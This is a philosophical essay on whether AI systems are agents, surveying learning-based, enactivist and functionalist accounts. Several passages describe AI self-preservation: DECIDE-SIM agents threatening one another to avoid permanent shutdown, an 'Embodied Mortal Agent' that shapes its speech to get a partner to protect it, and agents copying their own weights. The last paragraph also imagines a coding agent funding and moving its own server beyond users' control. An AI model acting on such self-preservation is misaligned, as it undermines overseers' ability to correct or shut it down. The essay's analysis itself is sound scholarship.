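Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, describes raising his arm to turn on his computer. Neurophysiology can surely explain why the arm moved, so what is left for his desire to explain? Fred Dretske answered in *Explaining Behavior* (1988) that the neural state explains why the arm moves now, but we also need to know why that state causes that movement rather than another. Learning can explain this in a way that involves what the state is about.

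Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, illustrates Dretske's theory with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. The bird's visual system enters a certain state when a red pellet is in front of it. The bird pecks at various things, finds that red pellets taste good, and comes to peck whenever it is in that state. It learns this partly because the state accompanies red pellets, so the past presence of red pellets helps explain why the state makes the bird peck today. Dretske says that the state now represents a red pellet, that the bird in some sense believes one is there, and that its pecking is an action.

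Dennett objected that evolution or a designer could set up the same kind of connection that learning does. The scarlet gilia, a plant Dretske discussed, changes the colour of its flowers at the height of summer, so something inside it must track the season. Dretske wanted to exclude such plants, and thermostats too. He argued that natural selection explains why there are plants wired this way, but not why this particular plant is. Similarly, if a school admits only children who can read, its policy explains why everyone in the class can read, but each child can read because somebody taught them.

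That is a real difference, but it's unclear why agency should depend on it. Frankfurt's spider moves its own legs when it walks, and it's hard to believe that it must learn something before this is true. Dretske shows how learning can make the content of an internal state matter to behaviour, but he doesn't show that learning is the only thing that can.

### Learning where an action leads

Butlin objects, conversely, that Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, a 2012 network that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories, meets them even though it doesn't seem to be pursuing anything. As it trained on labelled pictures, an internal pattern came to cause the output "panda" because the pattern correlated with pandas.

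What AlexNet lacks, in Butlin's view, is any sensitivity to where its outputs lead, since its answer never affects which picture comes next. In reinforcement learning, outputs do affect later inputs. Suppose a character in a computer game can take a coin worth 1 point, which ends the game, or climb a ladder, which earns nothing but leads to a fruit worth 10. A method called Q-learning keeps an estimate of the points that will follow from each action. After every action it calculates the error

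*R* + γ*Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)

and corrects part of it. *R* is the number of points just received, *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the old estimate for taking action *a* in situation *s*, *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) is the estimate for the best action in the next situation, and γ reduces the value of points that come later. Let γ be 0.9, start every estimate at 0 and correct half of each error. The first time the character climbs the ladder, the error is 0. Taking the fruit then raises the estimate for that action to 5. The second time, the error for climbing is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so the estimate for climbing rises to 2.25. The estimate for the coin can never exceed 1. The system will now favour the ladder, although climbing has never earned a point.

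Butlin therefore counts something as an agent if it selects its outputs through a process that includes learning and is sensitive to this kind of instrumental value. A robot programmed to get through one particular maze doesn't qualify, because it has learned nothing. Nor does a system that learns which of several slot machines pays best, because its choices don't change the situation it faces next.

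Pretraining alone doesn't make a language model an agent on this account. The training text already exists, so the model's guess at the next word can't affect what comes after it. When people later use the model to generate text, each word it produces becomes part of its input, but it has had no chance to learn to choose a word for its effect on later ones.

Reinforcement learning could change this, though the answer may depend on what we count as an output. If trainers score a chatbot's replies one at a time and each reply is a single output, the chatbot is like the system with the slot machines. If each token is an output, early tokens do affect later inputs. A coding agent trained on whole tasks is a clearer case. Running the tests early brings no reward by itself, but the results go back into the context and make a correct repair more likely, so training can favour running the tests because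 of that effect.

Butlin's account has the awkward consequence that two systems could behave identically and only one of them be an agent. If we knew what a game-playing system would do in every situation, we could train another network to copy it from examples, as AlexNet learned to label pictures. He says the copy would not be an agent, even if it made all the same moves, because its training took no account of where they led. The company DeepSeek did something similar, according to Barandiaran and Almendros, when it used a large model to generate about 800,000 chains of reasoning for smaller models to learn from. By Butlin's standard, a small model trained only by imitation would not be an agent, while the large one might be, even if both repaired a program in the same way.

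Butlin also accepts that an exact replica of a living adult, formed by chance in a swamp, would not be an agent at first. Most of us would find that hard to believe if the replica walked up to us and asked for something. He relies on a system's history partly because theories based only on what happens just before an output cannot easily distinguish AlexNet from a game-playing network, as neither does much reasoning. But this is less of a problem with AI agents that write a plan before they act.

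Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, suggests that a system may, in a sense, act for reasons if it searches ahead through a model of its environment. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) goes further and defines an agent by its ability to model what would happen if it acted in different ways. A system would probably acquire such a model by learning, but it could keep using the model after it stopped learning.

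### A history of one's own

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, require an agent to keep developing as an individual. It must have an accessible history, meaning past learning and achievements it can still draw on, and an adaptive repertoire, meaning a set of ways of interacting with its surroundings that can grow. For example, a capuchin monkey that learns from other monkeys to crack food open with a stone gains a new skill, and it may also gain a new goal, such as cracking open other objects.

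Coscientist, a system built on GPT-4 that plans and carries out chemistry experiments, falls short in both respects. It could search the web, read equipment manuals, run code and operate laboratory devices, but it could not add to these four tools, and its memory reset after each experiment. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil contrast it with the simulated characters that Park and colleagues placed in a virtual town in 2023. Each character's scaffold kept a growing record of the character's experiences. When a character called Sam first met Latoya, their conversation was added to his record and influenced how he treated her the next time. Within their simulation, these characters fit the model, although they sometimes retrieved the wrong memory or only part of one.

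Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil expected someone to combine the two designs soon, and coding agents now come close to doing so. They can save notes between sessions and write programs that they later use as tools. So this requirement no longer clearly excludes current systems, though many products still fail it.

The requirement also does not specify how long a history has to last. Coscientist used the results of earlier steps to choose later ones, so it had an accessible history during an experiment. Losing that history afterwards affects whether we can treat it as the same individual from one week to the next, but it is less obvious why it should affect whether the system acted during the experiment.

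Chai and Railton also link agency to learning, arguing that an agent acts on an expectation of what will happen, so every action tests that expectation. They write, "Inquiry is a form of agency, and agency is a form of inquiry." Their example is AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Its developers reported that it played better the less human input they gave it. An agent that ignored the results of its actions would miss much of the benefit of acting.

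Someone can act without learning anything from the action. A woman who posts a letter and never finds out whether it arrived has still posted it. Chai and Railton can accept this, since learning is only one of the seven capacities in their profile of an agent.

### What changes in current systems, and for how long

In commonly used chatbots and coding agents, the results of past actions can affect later behavior in three ways. During training, they can change the weights, and the changes last as long as that version of the model is in use. During a task, they go into the context, where they stay until the session ends or the scaffold cuts older text to make room. Between tasks, they can be saved as notes. ChatGPT, for example, has been able to keep facts about its users from one conversation to the next since 2024.

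A fourth possibility is to change the model's weights while the system is in use. Chai and Railton argue that models with fixed behaviour are no longer good enough for new environments, and they point to progress in test-time training, which updates the weights in this way. Test-time training is easily confused with test-time compute, which gives a model more computation for its reasoning but does not change its weights.

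Ekin Akyürek and colleagues tried test-time training on visual puzzles in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (2025). Before the model answered a puzzle, a program made variations of the puzzle's own examples and trained a small set of additional weights on them. This greatly improved the model's accuracy. But each puzzle had its own additional weights, so the model didn't build up experience from one puzzle to the next.

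Continual learning is the attempt to make such changes last. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues had a model write its own study material about a passage and then updated its weights on that material. The share of questions it could answer without seeing the passage rose from about a third to just under half. But as the researchers added more passages, it did worse on the earlier ones. This old problem is called catastrophic forgetting. Butlin mentions that DQN, a well-known system that learned to play Atari games, lost its ability to play one game when it was trained on another.

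Some companies already update a model's weights in response to use, but they do it by training a new version for everybody. In September 2025 Cursor, which makes a code editor, reported that it was releasing new versions of its autocomplete model several times a day, trained on which suggestions programmers had accepted or rejected. Each rejection therefore has a tiny influence on what everyone sees later. Agents that make lasting changes to their own weights while working for one user are still mostly experimental.

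### Four failures at a gate

Suppose a garden gate opens only if you pull it. A dog pushes it with her nose, fails to open it and gives up. Three AI systems face a simulated version of the gate, with one command for pushing and another for pulling. They also push until their time runs out. The next day, all four try again.

| | What it carries into the next attempt | How it could lose this |
|---|---|---|
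| Dog | A weaker tendency to push, and perhaps a memory of the gate | She forgets |
| Model with fixed weights and no notes | Nothing | – |
| Same model with a notes file | A sentence such as "Pushing did not open the gate" | Somebody deletes the file, or the scaffold fails to load it |
| Model in reinforcement learning | Possibly slightly different weights, but no record of the attempt | Later training reverses the change |

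The model without notes may still have been able to adapt on the first day, when its context filled up with failed pushes that could have led it to try pulling. Kenton and colleagues test for that kind of adjustment. It would also count as learning under Chai and Railton's definition, which is about revising expectations when they turn out to be wrong and doesn't mention weights. But the context disappeared overnight, so the next day the model was just as likely to start by pushing as it had been on the first.

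With a notes file, a model can behave differently from the first command onwards, even though its weights haven't changed. This helps only if the note is a good one. A model, like a dog, can draw the wrong lesson from a failure. If the model had written "The gate is locked", it might not try at all.

The effect of a failure on the model in reinforcement learning depends on its other attempts. A common method compares several attempts at the same problem, so a single successful pull would make pulling more likely in future. If every attempt failed equally, the comparison would give the training program nothing to reinforce. The dog may be better off here, because she can lose interest in pushing without ever having seen the gate open. However, any change to the model's weights would be passed on to every copy made from them, while the dog's lesson stays with her. Once training ends, the model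 is in the same position as the one with fixed weights.

### Acting without forming new memories

Barandiaran and Almendros compare a bare language model to the hero of *Memento*, who they say uses notes and photographs to "regain the agency that he lost due to his amnesia". He probably hadn't lost his agency, though. Without his notes he couldn't pursue a killer for months, but he could still drive a car, lie to someone or hide from a person chasing him.

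The case of Henry Molaison supports the view that an agent doesn't have to learn from what it does. After brain surgery in 1953, he could hardly form any new lasting memories of facts or events. He could still hold a conversation and do crosswords, and nobody concluded that he had stopped acting. His case isn't a perfect test, because he could still acquire skills. The psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace a star that he could see only in a mirror, and he improved over several days without remembering that he had done it before. Similarly, reinforcement learning changes a model's weights, but the model keeps no record of what happened.

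If a worse injury had also prevented him from acquiring skills, he would still be acting when he made a cup of tea, so an agent doesn't need to be able to learn anything lasting. He would need to respond to what was happening while he made it. For instance, he would have to stop pouring when the cup was full. But that is closer to Frankfurt's idea of guidance than to learning.

Unlike a language model that has only been pretrained, an amnesiac acted and learned for years before his injury. A coding agent trained by reinforcement learning on whole tasks has a past more like the amnesiac's, since its outputs during training had results that shaped its weights. The comparison with *Memento* therefore fits the coding agent better, and suggests that fixed weights are compatible with agency in its case.

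### Do notes count as the system's own memory?

In "The Extended Mind" (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers described Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York, he looks up the address and finds that it is on 53rd Street. Inga, who has a normal memory, recalls the address. Clark and Chalmers argued that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he opened the notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for Inga. He always has it with him, can consult it easily and trusts its contents. They also considered requiring that he had accepted the information in the past for it to count as a belief.

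An AI agent's notes can meet these conditions about as well as Otto's. The scaffold can load them at the start of every session, and the model will usually rely on them. Anybody with access to the file could add a false entry, and the model might be unable to tell, but somebody could tamper with Otto's notebook too.

Critics of Clark and Chalmers think that Otto's notebook is only a tool. Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa argued that written words, unlike thoughts, have meaning only by convention. Robert Rupert argued that human memory has characteristics that notebooks lack. For instance, what we already know can interfere with learning something new. A notes file doesn't behave like that either, since adding a line about one program leaves the line about another intact. The weights are more like human memory in this respect, as catastrophic forgetting shows.

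Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, nonetheless locate an AI agent's beliefs in such files. Writing about the characters in Park and colleagues' virtual town, they argue that the best candidate for a belief is a sentence in the character's memory record, because it has a meaning and directly affects what the character does. They compare the language model to the cerebral cortex, which does most of the thinking but is only part of a larger system.

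Otto's case is different because he was a complete person before he owned a notebook, so we have to ask whether the notebook became part of him. If "the agent" means the model, scaffold and files together, the notes are part of it from the start, but if it means the model alone, they are outside it and the critics' objections apply. The critics may be right that a notes file is not memory in the psychologist's sense, but the larger system can still use it to learn, as when it pulls the gate on the second day because pushing failed on the first.

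It also matters who wrote the note. If an engineer had written "Pull the gate" in the file, the system would behave just as well, but it would be following instructions rather than learning from what it did. Many notes files contain entries from both engineers and the system, so doing better in a second session doesn't by itself show that an agent learned from the first.

### Past learning or a present ability?

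Neither Dretske's argument nor Butlin's requires an agent to keep learning. If the bird that eats red pellets lost its ability to learn, it would still peck at them because of what it had already learned. Butlin says that a system is still an agent after engineers have frozen its weights. On his view, such a system becomes an agent gradually during training, as learning comes to explain more of its outputs.

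Butlin also thinks a history of learning explains why an agent can fail. A heart has the function of pumping blood because hearts were selected for pumping it, so a heart that stops pumping is malfunctioning. Similarly, he thinks a system has a goal when it produces its outputs because such outputs contributed to greater reward in the past. When it fails to achieve that goal, we can say it made a mistake by its own standard, not just that it did something we dislike.

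This is a good reason to care about an agent's history, but the swamp replica and the small model trained by imitation make it doubtful that history is necessary. If the small model represents what each command would do, and chooses a different command when the likely results change, it seems arbitrary to deny that it is acting just because another model did the trial and error. Knowing its history would still help us work out what it is aiming at, especially when its behaviour fits several goals.

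The arguments for a present ability to learn support a weaker conclusion, that an agent that can still learn copes with more situations and can develop aims and skills of its own, which is what van Lier and Muñoz-Gil care about. An agent without that ability may act well in one session but repeat the same mistake in the next. Its inability to learn could matter more than whether it counts as an agent to someone deciding whether to leave a coding agent unsupervised for a month.

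## Must an agent be alive?

Some biologists and philosophers think that a bacterium is an agent and a coding agent is not, even though a bacterium can't write a program, follow an instruction or remember last week. Their reason is that the bacterium's own actions keep it in existence. It will eventually fall apart if it stops finding food, whereas a coding agent's weights don't change if it stops halfway through a repair.

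This idea is central to enactivism, an approach to the mind that starts from how living things sustain themselves. Enactivism draws on the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who in the 1970s described a living thing as a network of processes that produces its own parts and boundary. They called this self-production autopoiesis.

### Three conditions

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde began *Defining Agency* (2009) with what most definitions of an agent share: a system does something by itself, in an environment, according to some goal or norm. They derived three conditions from this.

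The first condition, individuality, is that the system marks itself off from its surroundings. A desk, a lamp and a computer make up a "workplace" only because we find it useful to group them. The philosopher Hans Jonas thought that artefacts get their identity from the people who recognise them. If every agent needed an observer to define its boundaries, that observer, also an agent, would need another observer, and so on without end. Some things must therefore draw their own boundaries.

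Interactional asymmetry means that the agent is the source of what it does. This can't just mean that it supplies the energy, since a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work. Statistics on what influences what don't help much either, because a woman who dives off a cliff and a woman who falls off it move through the air in nearly the same way. Barandiaran and colleagues propose instead that an agent changes the conditions under which it and its surroundings affect each other:

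d*S*/d*t* = *F*_Q(*S*, *E*)

d*E*/d*t* = *G*_Q(*S*, *E*)

Δ*p* = *H*_T(*S*), where *p* is one of the conditions in *Q*

*S* is the state of the agent, *E* is the state of its environment, and *Q* is the set of conditions that govern how they interact. In the first two equations, agent and environment influence each other symmetrically. In the third, the agent's own state also changes one of the conditions for some period *T*. The diver's muscles push her off the ledge, which replaces solid ground with free fall. Gravity then pulls her down, but she caused the change in conditions. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that the modeler often has to choose what counts as a condition and what as a state.

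The last condition, normativity, is that the system can succeed or fail by a standard of its own. The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease come from her own body, but they aren't her actions, because they aren't directed at any goal of hers. A planet can't fail at anything, because it can't break the laws of physics. Barandiaran and colleagues think that a standard can arise from precariousness, the tendency of a system to fall apart unless it keeps rebuilding itself. Some things are then good or bad for the system, regardless of what an observer or designer wants.

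They test the conditions on five cases:

| Case | Individuality | Asymmetry | Normativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No |
| Cell that takes in water passively | Yes | No | Yes, if the water helps the cell |
| Person with Parkinson's tremors | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bacterium that swims towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Inside a bacterium, enzymes break down sugar and use the energy and material to make more enzymes and membrane, which holds the enzymes together. Each of these processes would eventually stop without the others, so together they form an individual whose boundary doesn't depend on an observer. They also make sugar good for the bacterium and certain other chemicals bad for it, which gives it norms.

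The bacterium swims by spinning its flagella, the long threads on its surface. It can detect only whether the sugar concentration around it is rising or falling, not where the sugar is. While the concentration rises, the bacterium tends to keep swimming in the same direction. When it falls, the flagella soon reverse, and the bacterium tumbles and sets off in a new direction. By changing how often it tumbles, it ends up, on average, where there is more sugar, which keeps its metabolism going. The third equation describes this asymmetry, with *p* as the rate of tumbling.

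Barandiaran and colleagues define an agent as a network of interdependent processes that adjusts how it interacts with its environment in ways that help maintain some of those processes. They don't mention cells or chemistry in this definition, and they say that life is sufficient for agency but not necessary. On their view, an agent needs the kind of organisation that living things have.

### How language models measure up

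Barandiaran and Almendros apply these conditions to language models. On individuality, they find it hard even to say what the system would be. It could be the text as it passes through the network, the network itself, which transforms any input in the same fixed way, or the hardware, which could run a spreadsheet just as well as a language model. None of these produces or repairs the others, since engineers build and maintain all of them.

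On normativity, they argue that the error measure used in training lies outside the system's own operation, and that nothing the model outputs puts its existence at risk. They also point out that a model can often find an error in its answer if a user asks it to look, but doesn't notice the error unprompted. This last piece of evidence is weaker now, since current models often correct themselves partway through a long chain of reasoning, and coding agents run tests without a reminder. The argument from precariousness doesn't depend on it, though, because a coding agent's existence isn't at risk whether or not it notices its mistakes.

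Barandiaran and Almendros are less strict about interactional asymmetry. A bare language model reacts to a prompt, and they compare it to something rolling down a slope. But they concede that a model with a scaffold can partly escape its reactive nature "by rewriting the landscape" it rolls through, since its outputs shape its later inputs. They could concede more, because a coding agent that opens a database connection or installs a program changes the conditions under which it and its environment interact, much as the diver does. It needs a user's request to start, but the bacterium also needs sugar to respond to. On their account, the coding agent still lacks a norm of its own to guide those changes, so the verdict rests mainly on the other two conditions.

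Barandiaran and Almendros call language models language automata and describe ChatGPT as "a library-that-talks", but they don't conclude that the models are trivial. In their terms, an automaton carries out operations, which we can describe by the end state they lead to, while an agent performs actions, which have a purpose for the agent. They use "task" as a neutral word for something that could be either, such as booking a ticket. Earlier automata needed commands in a programming language, whereas language models accept ordinary language, can partly check whether they have followed their instructions, and can give themselves commands. Training on human writing has given the models' outputs the structure of purposeful behaviour but, in Barandiaran and Almendros's view, has not given the models purposes. We can predict most of what a coding agent does equally well whether we call it an automaton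 or an agent, so the choice between the two words depends on whether purposes have to come from self-maintenance.

### Two arguments from biology

In *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry*, the biologist and philosopher Jaeger (2024) argues that artificial "agents" are not proper agents and won't become so. He gives three reasons. First, organisms manufacture themselves and so can set their own goals, while an algorithm receives both its target and its environment from someone else. Second, organisms have no equivalent of the separation between software and hardware, which computer engineers work hard to maintain. Third, organisms live in a "large world", where they must first work out what is relevant, while an algorithm works in a "small world" of problems that somebody has already defined.

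The first reason repeats the normativity condition. The second identifies a real difference, because the same weights can run on different servers, while a bacterium can't change bodies. But connecting this difference with agency needs a further argument. If a person could move to a new body and carry on with her plans, we would hardly say she had stopped being an agent.

The third reason was more convincing before AI agents existed. A user who complains that an online shop charges the wrong tax hasn't defined a problem in Jaeger's sense, and the coding agent has to find out which of several thousand files matter. Jaeger could answer that the agent's sense of relevance comes from text written by people who had to find their way in a large world. The Transmitter's *Johannes Jaeger explains why we should care* summarizes his view that living things must keep regenerating themselves and judging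 what is important to their survival. The bacterium has to do this and the coding agent doesn't, but that doesn't show that the coding agent can't judge what is important to a repair.

Kevin Mitchell, a neurogeneticist, gives an evolutionary version of the argument in *Free Agents* (2023). A living thing has to do work constantly to avoid decaying into its surroundings. Organisms whose responses helped them to persist left descendants, so a signal such as a rise in sugar came to mean, for the organism, that its current course was good for it and should continue. As nervous systems developed, organisms could weigh many such signals together, remember past results and compare possible actions. Mitchell argues that the whole organism then does things for its own reasons, and that the causes of its behaviour are not just the molecules inside it.

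Much of this describes how a system can come to act as a whole, and it could apply to something that isn't alive. Mitchell's evolutionary story explains where the first reasons came from. It would rule out artificial agents only if reasons could have no other source. Training is also a kind of selection, but it doesn't select networks for their ability to keep themselves running.

### Functionalism

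Functionalists identify a mental state by what it does, not by what it is made of or how it came about. Barandiaran and Almendros give the example of someone who reads that it will rain and takes an umbrella. To a functionalist, the belief about rain matters because, combined with knowledge about umbrellas, it leads to a sensible choice. A language model can make the same inference. List and Pettit's definition of an agent fits this approach because it requires only the right kinds of internal state.

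A functionalist rejects individuality as a requirement, because whether a system made its own parts is a fact about how it was built. She also rejects the idea that norms must come from the need to survive. A coding agent already corrects itself by a standard when it compares a test result with its plan and rewrites the code. It is hard to see what having to replace its own memory chips would add.

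Enactivists answer that the standard isn't the system's own. If an engineer switched the labels "pass" and "fail", the coding agent might work just as hard at breaking the shop, but relabelling a poison wouldn't make it good for a bacterium. This objection goes beyond the complaint that AI systems get their goals from others, because it also gives a condition for a system to have a goal of its own.

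However, the two sides may be closer than they appear, because the enactive definition is about organisation, and a functionalist could treat self-maintenance as one more function. Tomczyk (2024), in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, expects that a truly autonomous artificial system, if anyone ever builds one, will be functionally indistinguishable from an organism without being biologically alive. Some enactivists would resist this because they think the physical details of a body matter too. But for anyone who accepts Barandiaran and colleagues' definition, the dispute is about whether agency requires self-maintenance, not whether silicon can perform the same functions as living tissue.

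### Companies and cats

A company has no metabolism, but most of us would say it can launch a product or break a contract. This is a problem for any view on which only organisms can meet the individuality condition. Tomczyk argues in response that groups can meet all three conditions.

She draws on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who held that a social system consists of communications, not people. In a company, an order leads to an invoice, the invoice to a payment and the payment to a receipt. Each communication produces the next, so the company makes its own components, as a cell does. John Mingers objects that Luhmann never explains how communications produce one another without people to write and read them. The people aren't products of the company, and they can leave it or belong to several companies at once.

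Tomczyk's solution is that a group isn't alive but has living members, who supply its norms and activity. This keeps a much looser connection between agency and life, since an agent would have to contain something living but not be alive itself. Tomczyk says the same about a person who relies closely on a device to solve a problem. By that reasoning, a programmer and a coding agent could together form an agent, although the coding agent alone would not be one.

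It is also unclear how much the living part has to do. Suppose a company gradually replaces its staff with AI agents until the only human left is a shareholder who takes no part in running it. The company must still sell enough to pay for its servers or go bankrupt, so its own existence is precarious. When the shareholder dies, her shares pass to a trust and business continues. If the company was acting before her death, it is hard to believe that it stopped when she died.

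The kitten example raises a different problem for individuality. Barandiaran and colleagues say that the kitten isn't acting when its mother pulls it close, because the movement comes from outside it. Tomczyk relays Fred Cummins's point that if we count the cat family as one system, the movement comes from inside it and the family meets all three conditions. So observers seem to have a say in where an agent's boundary lies, as Abel and colleagues argued they do in every measurement of agency. Enactivists can reply that observers may choose among self-sustaining systems but can't invent them. Observers could choose the cat and her kittens, who sustain one another, but not the kitten and the sofa, which don't.

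### If survival no longer depended on it

If a woman's doctors gave her a body that never wore out or ran short of energy, nothing she did could help or harm her survival. She would still get out of bed, argue with her brother and practise the violin, and surely she would still be acting. This case is an objection to the normativity condition, because her standard for playing well can't come from a need to stay alive. It is also an objection to the requirement that an agent's behaviour should help to maintain the agent.

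Enactivists can answer that people maintain more than their bodies. Barandiaran and Almendros describe a person as a network of habits that lasts only because she keeps acting on them. Someone who thinks of herself as a philosopher works hard to get a sentence right because being a philosopher is part of who she is. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, traces this kind of autonomy back to self-maintaining protocells. The woman in the story would lose her ability to play if she stopped practising, so she still has something to maintain. The same answer covers a hunger striker, who risks her body to remain the campaigner she is.

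But suppose her skills and character can't fade either. When the doorbell rings, she wonders who it is and goes to look. An enactivist could say that she is no longer acting, which is very hard to accept. Or he could say that her standards are still her own because they grew out of a life in which she had something to lose. The second answer would make her agency depend on her history and, like Butlin's theory, would imply that an exact replica of her wasn't acting. The thought experiment shows at least that precariousness isn't what we look for when deciding whether somebody is acting.

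The appeal to habits also raises the question of whether an AI agent could have them. The dispositions in fixed weights are a poor match, since they don't strengthen with practice or fade without it. A persona is a better candidate. Each reply in character goes back into the context and makes the next reply in character more likely, so the pattern helps to sustain itself during the conversation. To meet the enactive definition, the persona would also have to steer the conversation away from anything that might break the pattern. Training has usually put the default persona into the weights, so it would mostly return if somebody wiped the context.

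### Why a flame doesn't act

The heat of a candle flame melts and vaporises wax, and the burning vapour produces more heat. The flame keeps itself going, has a fairly clear shape and goes out without wax or air. It seems to have individuality and perhaps even normativity, since a draught is bad for it. Yet nobody thinks it acts as an agent does. This suggests that self-maintenance isn't enough to make something an agent, and the example of the violinist suggests that it isn't necessary either.

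Tomczyk discusses two answers. The physicist Howard Pattee held that an agent must be able to select between alternatives, whereas each state of a flame follows from the one before. But the bacterium's chemistry also obeys physical laws, so this answer needs an account of what selection is. Ezequiel Di Paolo's clearer answer is that an agent must be adaptive, meaning it can detect that things are getting worse for it and change what it does in time. The bacterium does this when it tumbles as the sugar thins out, but the flame burns the same way until the wax is gone.

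Requiring regulation rules out the flame, but it makes agency depend less on self-maintenance and more on regulation, which coding agents are good at. A bacterium both sustains itself and regulates, whereas a flame only sustains itself and a coding agent only regulates. Enactivists think that an agent must do both for the same end, because otherwise its regulation is for somebody else's benefit. A functionalist will say that regulation must be what makes the bacterium an agent, since the flame sustains itself and is not one.

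### Simulated bodies that can fail

Some researchers have tried to add what language models lack. A body alone wouldn't satisfy enactivists, since a factory robot has one and isn't an individual in their sense. Others think the body is what matters. Miller (2025), in *An Eye for an 'I'*, argues that an agent must sense and manipulate the world it inhabits, but that some AI models already do this at a low level, for instance in a simple game.

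Chen and Chen (2026), in *Synthetic Linguistic Agency*, combine a simulated body with the possibility of losing it. They start from an enactive theory on which a speaker needs embodiment, participation in language and precariousness, and they turn these into criteria for artificial systems:

SLA(*x*) = *E*(*x*) ∧ *LP*(*x*) ∧ *Pr*(*x*)

The symbol ∧ means "and", so a system *x* has synthetic linguistic agency only if it meets all three conditions. Embodiment (*E*) requires a lasting state that limits what the system can do and carries forward the effects of its actions. A simulated body can meet this condition. Linguistic participation (*LP*) requires that each side's expressions change how the other behaves later. Precariousness (*Pr*) requires that the system's ability to continue can deteriorate, partly because of its own actions, and that this affects its behaviour.

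A chatbot with no memory meets none of the criteria. A personal assistant that saves notes about its user meets only the second, and a robot that carries out spoken commands meets only the first. But Chen and Chen identify six existing systems that meet all three. In one of them, DECIDE-SIM, four language-model agents each have a supply of power that shrinks every turn. They can bargain with, threaten or help one another, and an agent whose power reaches zero shuts down permanently.

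Chen and Chen then built an "Embodied Mortal Agent". It learns how different ways of speaking affect a partner's willingness to protect it, and it chooses its words according to how the partner's response will affect its health and expected remaining life. The method builds on homeostatic reinforcement learning, in which the reward depends on the state of the body. In a simple version, the reward is how much closer an action brings a bodily variable to its target. If the target for energy is 100 and the agent has 60, food worth 20 units cuts the gap from 40 to 20, for a reward of 20. If the agent already has 95, the same food takes it to 115, so the gap grows from 5 to 15 and the reward is −10.

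Chen and Chen tested what the body contributed by comparing continuations from the same saved state that differed in one connection. The agent's choice of words depended on its bodily condition and its history with the partner. When damage lasted from one encounter to the next, what the agent said affected the rest of its life. When the researchers reset the body each time, its words still influenced the partner but no longer affected how long the agent could continue.

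These comparisons show that the body matters, because resetting it changes the consequences of speaking. They can't show that the agent has anything at stake in the enactive sense, because the designers decided that health would fall and that the agent would take account of it. Chen and Chen claim only that their system has linguistic agency under their own operational definition, which is quite broad. In another of the six systems, alem, an agent that loses its health can't act until it is revived. In a third, by Yoshida and Man, running out of energy ends the episode. This isn't much like dying, because in reinforcement learning the trained network usually remains intact and ready for the next episode.

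### Language models that reproduce

Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, tests the Darwinian definition of life, one of five families of definitions. It requires a system to reproduce with variations that its offspring inherit. Hintze drops the usual condition that the system be chemical. An AI agent that copies its own weights to another computer reproduces but doesn't evolve, because the copy is perfect.

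In Hintze's replicators, a small language model receives the prompt "Let there be life!" and outputs a string of text, its genome. A surrounding program, the "box", runs this text as computer code. The code builds a new, untrained network and trains it on the genome until the network can repeat the text. The box then gives the new model the same prompt, and the cycle starts again. Because the box samples the output at random, some copies contain errors, which are the mutations.

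The first working genome was 1,791 bytes long and built a network with about 1.2 million weights. Hintze followed it for three generations and sampled 20 offspring in each. Of these 60, 43 were exact copies and the other 17 had fatal mutations. For example, `offspring.model` became `ox.tering.model`, and the box couldn't find the file. Hintze then added 1,027 bytes of comments, which the computer ignores. In one mutant, "ever" in a comment turned into "evs.", and all 20 of its offspring inherited the change.

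In further experiments, selection improved the replicators and adapted them to narrow niches. It also favoured accurate copying. Unlike an organism, a language model can reduce its mutation rate to zero, which may end its evolution. Larger models are much harder to reproduce. When Hintze had Qwen3-0.6B, a small commercial model, teach a successor from its own outputs, the genome survived almost unchanged but only part of the knowledge did, and the process took billions of tokens and days of computing. However, large models can write such genomes, and five of the nine leading models he asked produced one that replicated and had offspring that also replicated.

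One obvious objection is that the box carries out most of the replication process. Hintze replies that every organism relies on surroundings it didn't make, and that a virus relies on its host for its entire metabolism. This is a fair defence of the claim that his replicators reproduce, but reproduction isn't one of the enactive conditions. A mule clearly acts when it refuses to cross a bridge, even though it can't reproduce. It is doubtful that viruses act at all, though they reproduce in enormous numbers. Hintze's models don't adjust to a shortage or avoid a threat. They output a string when the box prompts them, and the box controls when that happens. So if these systems are alive by the Darwinian definition, they are a better example of life without agency than of artificial agency.

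### Can a designed need be real?

The Embodied Mortal Agent's need for protection shouldn't be dismissed just because somebody designed it. In 2015 geneticists reported strains of *E. coli* that they had altered to depend on an artificial amino acid, to keep the bacteria from surviving outside the laboratory. This designed need is as real as any other, because without the amino acid the bacteria die, unable to make essential proteins.

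The bacterium's need for protein differs from a simulated agent's health score because it can't be removed while leaving the rest of the bacterium working. The bacterium's other processes depend on proteins. In a typical simulation, one rule reduces the score and another stops the agent when the score reaches zero. If a programmer deletes the second rule, the agent will talk, plan and move as well as before.

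Defenders of simulated needs could object to this comparison because deleting the rule changes the laws of the agent's world. Our need for food would also disappear if the laws of our world changed so that nobody had to eat, but it is still real now. This is a good reply if "the agent" means the character inside the simulation. A difference of degree remains, since a single rule connects the character to its health while thousands of reactions connect the bacterium to its food. Researchers could narrow the gap by simulating a body whose parts supply and repair one another, so that the agent lost its memory or its ability to plan as the body failed.

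A robot that must find its charger before its battery runs out has a real need, rather than a simulated one, and acts on it, although it can't make its own parts. A coding agent needs electricity and working chips, but technicians look after those. If it had to earn the money for its server and knew how to move to a cheaper one, it would come much closer to the enactive definition. It would have at least one aim that a user couldn't remove by rewording a request, and a better claim to be acting on its own behalf. It is less clear that this would change what it does when it finds and deletes the line that charges tax twice.

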